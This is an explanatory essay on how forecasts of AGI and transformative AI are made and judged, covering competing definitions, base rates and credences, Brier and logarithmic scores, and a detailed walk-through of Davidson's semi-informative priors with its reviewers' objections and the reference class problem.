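# Forecasting transformative AI: base rates, reference classes and the charge of informed speculation

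## What separates a forecast of AGI from informed speculation?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers, forecasting groups and companies publish dates for its arrival, often with probabilities. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Critics object that such probabilities have no basis in past cases, because nothing like AGI has arrived before. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a version of this objection to estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Other critics contrast AGI forecasting with climate science, which has long records and tested physics. Defenders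 answer that similar cases, measured trends and scored track records make the forecasts better than guesses, though imprecise.

### What the forecasts are about

Some of the disagreement comes from people forecasting different things under one name. AGI was once a term used in technical papers, and Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has shifted. OpenAI's charter ties AGI to "most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopt a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, but concede that it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

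Surveys of researchers usually use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead of AGI, and they define it in at least two ways. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines HLMI as a machine that does the work of most professions no worse than a typical person would. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second standard is much higher, since a machine that was only as good as an average accountant, nurse and lawyer could meet the first but not the second.

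Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because the definition is based on effects rather than abilities, an unreleased AI in a laboratory could meet most definitions of AGI without being transformative.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between capability, deployment and societal change. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that developed the system. Deployment follows when widely used products or workflows include the capability. Societal change comes when the effects on productivity, labor markets or national security are measurable on a large scale. The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector.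 Software may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Computer scientists typically forecast the capability and economists the effects, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Feasibility and adoption are easy to confuse, even for people who know the difference. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. They asked another group of the respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and that forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment. But the survey told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and Grace and colleagues suspect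 that some respondents may also have read the question as being about adoption. They have no firm explanation for the 69-year gap between two nearly identical events.

Different definitions of AGI do not fully explain why forecasts differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert on the institute's panel gave 2050 as the date, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Lifland and colleagues set a higher bar for ability, yet give roughly even odds that AI will meet it before 2028. The panel's conditions on cost and commercial release push its date back, but hardly by two decades. The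 panel also answered in April and May 2026, before some of the evidence that changed Lifland and colleagues' forecast, but the two groups still disagree about how quickly AI will advance.

### Base rates and credences

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to have an accident next year by looking at what happened to similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who had an accident is the base rate. If 50 of 1,000 insured drivers in a city had an accident last year, the base rate is 5%. If the insurer also knows the driver's age and type of car, it can narrow the class, and the figure might become 6%. No class is clearly the correct one. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also use the example of car insurance, suggest that estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurer.

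The insurer's 5% is a frequency, a measure of how often accidents happened. When the insurer applies it to one driver, who will either have an accident or not, it becomes a credence, a degree of belief. AGI will arrive for the first time only once, if at all, so "30% by 2035" can only be a credence. That isn't a defect in itself, since a probability for next month's election is also a credence. A credence can rest on a frequency, on other evidence, or on very little, and the dispute is over which of these is true of AGI forecasts.

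An outside view estimates a driver's risk of crashing from the record of similar drivers. An inside view starts from how the particular case works, as when a passenger has watched this driver text at the wheel. A forecaster taking an outside view of AGI might ask how often ambitious research programs reached their goal within fifty years. One taking an inside view might track how much of the work at AI companies is already done by AI and project that forward.

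### How to score a probability

No single outcome can show that a credence of 70% was wrong, but the outcomes of many questions can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Calibration is necessary for good forecasting but not sufficient, as an invented example shows.

Three people forecast the same twenty events, ten of which happen. Ana gives ten of the events an 80% chance, and eight of those happen. She gives the other ten a 20% chance, and two of those happen. Ben gives every event a 50% chance. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts do not distinguish one event from another. Cleo sorts the events into the same two groups as Ana, but gives them chances of 99% and 1%.

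The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The logarithmic score, as used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both scores.

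| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% or 20% | Yes | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Ben | 50% | Yes | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Cleo | 99% or 1% | No | 0.196 | 0.929 |

Ana scores best under both rules. Cleo does better than Ben on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score, which penalizes near-certain forecasts far more heavily when they turn out wrong. If Cleo had said 0% for an event that then happened, her Brier penalty on that question would have been 1 and her logarithmic penalty infinite. The choice of rule therefore matters most when people give extreme probabilities, as some do for AGI in the next year or two.

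### Four tests

These ideas suggest four tests for a forecast:

- **Resolvable target:** people can settle the question as true or false by criteria fixed in advance.
- **Stated probability:** the forecaster gives a number, not only a word such as "likely" or "imminent".
- **Checkable derivation:** others can follow the steps from evidence to number and dispute them.
- **Relevant record:** the forecaster or the method has scored results on questions of the same kind.

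Predictions of AGI often don't define what would count as AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich closed the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with the line "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction came without a definition, so nobody knows how to grade it a year later. Claims that AGI already exists have the same problem. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

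A numerical threshold helps only if the forecaster also fixes the conditions of the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI must explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A prediction that some AI would reach 90% by September 2026 would therefore have been true or false depending on the setup.

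Some forecasting projects rely on people's judgment to decide whether AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives results from a 2022 tournament that asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median forecast among superforecasters, people with top records in scored tournaments, was 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks whether more than half of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists. Both questions can be resolved, but only by recording opinions. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses concrete criteria instead. Sarma and colleagues think that this narrows the target and so makes its dates earlier. Its median was about 2033 in early 2026.

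A probability is the easiest of the four to supply, but it can be hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, half of that 80%. The experts' 75% date is 2065, which gives an unconditional chance of about 60%, so even odds fall somewhere between the two years. These figures are rough because they multiply medians. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and others for its chance by given years. Even odds were 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 in the second's. The researchers do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

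Lifland and colleagues show much of how they derived their forecast, so a reader can reject any of the steps. They start from an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup, keep only the runs of their model that match it, and compare the result with simpler extrapolations. Even in their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%, and they call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

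Readers may be able to check a forecast's calculation even when its inputs are unsound. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list "huge weaknesses" in one of their earlier methods, which predicted the automation of coding from the length of tasks that AI can complete. It was unclear what length, if any, would amount to full automation. A base-rate model by the researcher Tom Davidson also combines clear arithmetic with contestable inputs. According to Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors*, it depends heavily on the chance of success in the first year of research, which comes from a subjective selection of reference classes. In expert surveys, readers can repeat the averaging but cannot check how each of the 2,778 researchers reached an answer.

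AGI forecasts are weakest on track record. Sarma and colleagues observe that no forecast of AGI has resolved, and that skill on a short, well-specified question, such as whether an AI will pass 90% on a certain exam by a certain year, may not carry over to a long and vague one. Track records do exist for nearer-term questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario. How much these results count for AGI depends on whether they concern questions "of the same kind", which is again a judgment about reference classes.

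### From a coin toss to AGI

None of the tests has a clear threshold for passing. Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum, according to how closely the process that produces them resembles the one that produced past cases. The table applies the four tests to their examples and to an election.

| Event | Target | Probability | Derivation | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Settled at once | 50% | Symmetry, or a count of tosses | As long as anyone likes |
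| Car accident | Settled by the year's claims | About 5% in the example above | Counts of similar drivers | Very large |
| Election | Settled by an official result | Widely published | Polls and past elections | Many races, fewer for any one office |
| Eurozone exit | Clear once a country leaves | Possible to state | Depends on a disputed reference class | No exits, but many scored geopolitical questions |
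| AGI | Disputed unless the forecaster defines it | Widely published | Surveys, trends and models with judged inputs | None for AGI, some for nearer AI milestones |

In 2015 a Greek exit from the Eurozone seemed possible, though no country had ever left. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, argued that even this apparently unique event belonged to several reference classes: failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Each could supply a base rate, though the rates might differ. Tetlock thinks such events are about as unusual as forecasters can handle, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual. AGI could arrive without any catastrophe, so how unusual its arrival would be is a separate question.

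Calling a forecast "informed speculation" does not show which of the tests it has failed. Benaich's "AGI 2027" has no definition or stated probability, but he grades his predictions every year. Of the previous ten, he counted two right, five partly right and three wrong, and he counted a prediction as right only if every condition in it held. The Forecasting Research Institute supplies a definition and probabilities, but none of its questions about AGI has resolved. Lifland and colleagues derive their forecast in unusual detail, but an outsider would struggle to verify one of their milestones, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. A forecaster can meet a critic's demand for a definition in an afternoon, but nobody can meet a demand for a track record of AGI forecasts before AGI arrives.

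## How can a base rate for AGI be calculated?

Nobody can count past arrivals of AGI, so a base rate for it has to come from something else. Davidson (2021) made the fullest attempt to find one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, the usual starting date for AI as a research field. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI can do.

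Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He lets several programs together count as AGI, but only if they cost no more than a human doing the same work. He chose 2036 to allow comparison with a 2016 estimate by Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, who gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

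### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability this person should give to a sunrise tomorrow. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is far too confident after only three days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising every day, and that before any observations every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Updating on N sunrises by Bayes' rule then gives (N + 1)/(N + 2), or 80% after three days. Dividing sunrises by days gives the same answer if two imaginary days are added to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

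Davidson first applies the rule to AGI in the simplest way. Each calendar year is a trial, and the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 all failed. With the two imaginary trials, the record has one success in 66, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66, or 1.5%. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. That leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036.

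He rejects the 20% because of what the same rule implies about 1956. The rule starts from an imaginary record of one success and one failure, so it gives the first year of AI research a 50% chance of producing AGI, and the first ten years a 91% chance (1 − (1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11)). Nobody who knows how long ambitious research projects take would have believed that. The error also affects present estimates, because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it hasn't come so far, when there was already good reason for doubt before anyone had tried.

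Another fault of the rule is that its results depend on the length of a trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year a better unit than a month. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

The same weakness affects the familiar rule of thumb that something that has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. Laplace's rule implies roughly this, since after 64 years without success it gives a 50% chance of success within the next 65. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Few people would guess that it will stand for only one more month, because they know most buildings last much longer.

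A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the post that announced the work, proposed counting the people who think about AI timing instead of the years elapsed. If their number grows exponentially, most of them live near the end of the period, and the typical one lives only one doubling before AGI. This would support the opposite conclusion, that AGI is much closer. But the argument assumes that a person asking the question today is a random draw from everyone who will ever ask it, and the evidence doesn't settle whether to count people or years.

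### Four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule and makes its hidden choices adjustable. There are four of them.

| Input | What it sets | Laplace's rule | Davidson's main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance that the first trial produces AGI | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes | How slowly failures lower the estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | The year from which failures count | 1956 | 1956 |
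| Trial definition | What counts as one attempt | A calendar year | A calendar year, then others |

The mathematics is short. A beta distribution, a standard family of curves over the values from 0 to 1, represents the uncertainty about p. It works like a record of imaginary successes and failures, and each real failure adds one to the failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

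1/(N + n/v).

With one virtual success this becomes 1/(N + n). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials, after the same cancelling as before, is

1 − (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1).

For N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this gives 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 20% again. With one virtual success, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is exactly 50%. A person who chooses 1/300 therefore gives AGI even odds of taking more than 299 years.

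The number of virtual successes represents how firmly someone holds their initial estimate. Suppose they start at 1/100 a year and then see fifty years of failure. With 0.1 virtual successes, their estimate drops to 1/600, which Davidson thinks is far too large a change because the failures weren't surprising. With 10, it drops only to 1/105, and to 1/110 after a hundred years of failure, which he thinks is too small a change. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, choosing between them makes little difference, since 0.5 gives a 3.6% probability of AGI by 2036 and 1 gives 4.2%.

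The choice of start date looks like a bigger problem, because people could defend very different dates. Computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable around 2000, at about $1 billion. Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols around 1650. Someone could even argue that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% for a start date of 2000, 8.9% for 1956, 3.3% for 1650 and 0.22% for 5000 BC.

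Davidson considers the last of these misleading, since a year in the Bronze Age contributed much less to technology than a year in the twentieth century. He therefore weights the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress. Depending on the measure, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a start in 5000 BC gives about 3%, not much below the 4.2% for a start in 1956.

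The estimate no longer depends on how time is divided into trials if one fixes the chance of success over a long period and calculates the first-trial chance from it. Suppose that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first twenty years of research. N must then be 181 with yearly trials and 2,161 with monthly trials, and either way the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 5.3%. Davidson uses reference classes to find a sensible figure for the long period.

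### Four reference classes

Of the four inputs, the first-trial probability has by far the most influence on the answer. With calendar-year trials, one virtual success and a start in 1956, it produces these results:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.52% |

Davidson uses four classes of past or present cases to narrow down the base rate. He chose them because he could get a number out of each, and doesn't claim they are the most relevant.

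| Reference class | Figure for the first-trial probability | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
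| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the ambitious technologies, he lists eleven achievements from fields such as physics, medicine and transport, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so it makes research look easier than it is. To allow for this, he bases his conservative estimate on a 25% chance of AGI within a century of sustained work, which the formula converts to 1/300. He bases his optimistic estimate on a 50% chance within fifty years, or 1/50, and his lower bound on a chance of just over 3% within a century, or 1/3000. These percentages are judgments about how a typical ambitious field fares, rather than proportions from a sample of fields that includes the failures.

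One can check the method against the technologies people are now trying to build. If it gave every ambitious project a good chance of success, it would predict a large number of revolutionary inventions. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, would arrive within ten years. Dividing that limit evenly would give each technology an annual probability of about 1/200. He sets a looser limit of 1/100, or 1/300 if one expects fewer than 0.25 arrivals. He considers the idea behind this check highly relevant but puts "very little stock" in its numbers.

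A commenter on another copy of *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raised much the same worry, arguing that the prior should also fit mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, highly accurate forecasting ten or more years ahead, and medicine that extends lives faster than people age. Davidson answers that the inputs should change for stranger goals. No serious field has the philosopher's stone as a central aim, people looked for it for many centuries without success, and it may well be impossible, whereas humans show that general intelligence can exist. This seems right for the philosopher's stone but is less clear for mind reading, which has some researchers behind it and no known obstacle in principle. The commenter's four examples may each deserve a probability of a few percent.

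One way to estimate a base rate for AGI is to look at how rarely technologies have had effects as large as AGI would. Davidson assumes that two developments in history have changed work and society about as much as AGI would, and that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one of the technologies that could have such an effect, so its own chance must be lower, and he puts the upper limit at 1/130 per year. This limit is based on at most two cases, and perhaps neither really matches AGI, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

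The figure for mathematics comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looked at how long notable conjectures remained open. An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. These are the best data in any of the four classes, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI and ranks the class last. Estimates for the class he ranks first differ by a factor of 60, enough to change the probability of AGI by 2036 from 0.5% to 12%.

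He weighed the four together rather than combining them by formula, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300, "perhaps higher", as his single estimate. He called all the arguments fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three in either direction. Varying 1/300 by that factor alone puts the probability of AGI by 2036 anywhere from 1.6% to 8.9%.

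### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year in which ten people work on AI is a much weaker attempt than one in which 20,000 do. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial, both of which raise the result.

In one of them, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He counts percentage increases because the person in isolation has no idea whether AGI takes thousands of researcher-years or billions. If each researcher-year were a separate trial, exponential growth in the field would put nearly all the probability within a period of about twenty years, which is much more certainty than this person could have.

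Davidson sets the first-trial probability using the growth rate of a typical field. Research effort in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and he chooses the probability so that, if AI research had grown at this rate, the result would match the one based on calendar years. But AI research grew faster. Estimates of its growth ranged from 3% to 21% a year, and Davidson preferred a figure of about 11%, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers.

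At 11% growth, each calendar year contains roughly 2.5 times as many trials as it would in a typical field. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 159 trials, and the next sixteen years as about 40. Putting these into the earlier formula gives 1 − 458/498, or 8%, close to the 7.9% that he reports. The result only doubles, even though there are 2.5 times as many trials, because the additional trials before 2020 all failed.

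Under the other definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. To convert research into computing power, Davidson uses OpenAI's work on image recognition, which found that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 44 in seven years. Researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of computing power.

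He also needs a forecast of computing power in 2036. He expected its price to fall by a factor of 100 after 2020. The most expensive training run at the time, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million, and he considered two limits on spending for a single run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% under the lower limit and 13% under the higher one. After adding estimates based on the computing done by human brains and by evolution, he arrives at 15%. This base rate therefore depends on forecasts of spending and prices as well as on information about the past.

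### The combined estimate

Davidson gives each definition some initial weight, reserves some for the possibility that AGI can never exist, and then adjusts the weights according to how well each version of the calculation predicted that AGI would not exist in 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% later | 20% on 1956, 80% later |
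| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

He acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition. He then adjusts them by ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a person gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, with calendar years as trials. A first-trial probability of 1/10 would have implied an 88% chance of AGI by 2020. After 64 failures, the weight on 1/10 falls from a third to about 7%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed fixed.

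The same updating means that a very optimistic starting point can lower the forecast. If the person initially gives 20% to AGI being impossible and otherwise assumes a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failures raise the probability that AGI is impossible to 67%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then only 5.9%, lower than the 7.9% that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/50. Davidson takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

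The 64 years of failure are poor evidence that AGI is far away. People often argue that AGI is very unlikely to come soon because AI researchers have promised it for decades and never delivered it. In this framework, with calendar-year trials from 1956, the failures do limit the chance of AGI by 2036 to at most 20%, however high the first-trial probability. But Davidson finds that they can't justify a number much below 5%. A person who says 1% must have thought from the beginning that AGI would take many hundreds of years, since 64 failures barely change a first-trial probability of 1/1000.

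The central estimate implies that AGI is unlikely even by the end of the century, which was conservative by the standards of the foundation that published it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a later online discussion, one participant recalled that the foundation's model based on computing power had a median of about thirty years and that this estimate implied significantly longer timelines.

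### Carrying the calculation to the end of 2026

Davidson expected some readers in 2021 to rule out AGI within the next five years, so he reran the central model on the assumption that AGI would still not exist in 2025. This lowered the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The figures in this paragraph and the next two are new calculations using his formula for the simple version, not his published results. If AGI has not been developed by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by then is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. Nearly all of the drop from 4.2% comes from the shorter period, since the chance for a single year falls only from 1/364 to 1/370.

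The calculation would give 2.6% whether AI had made no progress since 2020 or could do every cognitive task except one by 2026, because the person in isolation doesn't hear about AI's progress. The versions based on researchers and computing power would reflect a boom in AI spending, but they count every past increase that didn't produce AGI as another failure. Davidson mentions a related drawback, which is that none of his trial definitions treats rapid growth as a sign of progress, even though people usually join a field because earlier work in it went well.

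A 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036 means odds of 10 to 369. Raising that to even odds would take evidence about 37 times more likely to appear if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't. Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds to a more demanding kind of AI before 2028. Starting from the base rate of 1/370 for the year 2027, that would take evidence favoring AGI by a factor of 369. Forecasts like theirs are based almost entirely on what AI has done recently rather than on a base rate of this kind.

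Davidson himself lists the exclusion of such evidence among the weaknesses of his framework. He presents the result as a starting point that people should adjust after looking at AI's achievements, expert surveys and economic trends, and he says those who trust such evidence more will rely on his estimate less. In 2021 he thought the gap between existing AI and AGI made his near-term figures too high. By 2026 the excluded evidence mostly supports higher figures, so leaving it out now makes his near-term figures too low.

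The method also has no track record. Davidson suggested testing it on the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, to see whether its probabilities would have been well calibrated, but left this to future research. Such a test would be more informative than adjusting the inputs again, although someone would have to collect the failed predictions as carefully as the successful ones.

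### What the reviewers objected to

Three academic reviews accompanied the report, each with a reply. In one, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected to the draft's central estimate of 7.3% because the decimal place suggested more precision than the argument supported. Davidson writes in the published version that he doesn't consider anything beyond one significant figure meaningful, and he gives the headline result as about 8%. Rounding resolves that objection, but a single figure of 8% still looks more certain than a range from 1% to 18%.

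The economist Robin Hanson also reviewed a draft. He wrote in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the introduction, so a reader who trusts the mathematics can skip the rest, while less ideal papers scatter them throughout and make the reader dig. This complaint partly applies to Davidson's report. The growth rate of a typical research field, the exchange rate between researchers and computers, and the largest training budget in 2036 all affect the 8%, and each appears deep in the report. However, Davidson published a tool in which readers can enter their own inputs, so they can easily change an assumption once they have found it.

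Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, though he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He objected mainly to using a single probability. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads 50%, even though their states of knowledge are very different. Halpern would keep a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, instead of averaging them into one.

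Davidson's reply gives an example in which this would change a decision. Of five equally plausible distributions, one implies that AGI is near and the other four imply that it is far away. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while doing nothing is worth 1 in both cases. Investing has an average value of 3/5, so a person who maximizes expected value does nothing. A person who wants to limit the worst regret invests, because investing needlessly loses 1, while failing to invest when AGI is near loses 2. Averaging the five distributions rules out the second approach, because the average no longer shows how they differ.

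Halpern also doubted that the chance of success stays constant from one trial to the next. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, the calculation should change after each one. The chance could also change if a government turned against AI research, or if a country attacked a rival that seemed close to AGI. He suspected that ten clever people would think of many more such factors. Davidson accepted that the model probably leaves out considerations that nobody had thought of, and said readers should treat it as one perspective among several.

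### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

The most dismissive objection came from a commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 Epoch AI guide to the model. The commenter argued that there is no clear first trial of AGI, so it makes no sense to give one a probability, let alone to connect it with the success of later trials. The commenter concluded that the prior was "useless" and not even semi-informative.

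Each year of AI research builds on the last, so the years are not independent trials, and AGI had no real chance of arriving in 1957. Davidson concedes this but argues, in an appendix on the adequacy of the framework, that his results don't depend on assuming independent trials. One can start instead with a curve that shows how likely AGI is to exist after each amount of effort. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is then shorthand for a curve that reaches 25% after 100 years and 50% after 299. Readers can judge whether that curve is plausible without treating each year as a trial.

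He then argues that other reasonable curves would give similar answers. If two people agree on how hard AGI looked at the outset, how much to learn from failure and how fast research will grow, he expects their estimates for 2036 to differ by less than a factor of two. In one test, he kept the first-year chance at 1/300 and let the curve decline more slowly than his own. The estimate rose from 4.2% to at most 5.3%.

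Davidson also tested a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, such as automating teaching and automating driving, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. Because he kept the chance within the first century at 25%, the probability removed from the early years moved to later ones, and the result for 2036 rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. A model in which the steps must happen in order behaved similarly after about fifty years.

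These models agree because none of them includes information about how many steps are left. Suppose three independent achievements are still missing, and each has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, as under Laplace's rule. The chance that all three arrive by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If only one is missing, the chance is 20%. The number of remaining steps matters more than most of the inputs that Davidson varies, and people who follow AI closely disagree about it.

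He calls his defense of the framework inconclusive and allows one exception to the factor of two. A different model could give a very different answer if it assumed that AGI was especially likely or unlikely to arrive between 2020 and 2036. Someone isolated since 1956 would have no reason to assume that, but someone who knows what AI could do in 2026 has many, so the reply to the commenter succeeds only under the restrictions of the thought experiment.

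The 25% figure itself also doesn't have much support. It is the chance that a field like AI reaches its central goal within a century, and it determines the answer almost entirely when the trials are calendar years. It comes from Davidson's reading of a list of successful fields, and reviewers proposed other lists. AGI might belong with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon, of which people have achieved only the last. It might belong with hard business problems, or with inventions conceived long before people could build them, such as Charles Babbage's computer. Davidson isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these classes would suggest.

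## Why do different reference classes give different answers, and can one be right?

Davidson's reviewers could propose rival lists of past cases because AGI fits many descriptions. It is an ambitious research goal, a labor-saving technology, a product that companies keep promising, and a possible cause of much faster economic growth. Each description puts AGI in a different group of past cases, and those groups had different outcomes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and were discussing it long before anyone forecast AGI.

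### One event, several classes

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn asked readers to imagine two statistics about the island of Madeira. Nine out of ten English people who live there are harmed by it, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who live there benefit. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. The class of English residents gives a 90% chance that Madeira will harm him, and the class of residents with tuberculosis gives a 90% chance that it will help him, even though both statistics may be accurate.

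John Smith's doctor would like to know how English people with tuberculosis have fared in Madeira, but perhaps nobody has counted. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how many cases make a statistic reliable, and a narrower class has fewer cases. If the doctor keeps adding details, the class shrinks to Smith alone, and he hasn't gone to Madeira yet, so there is no outcome to count.

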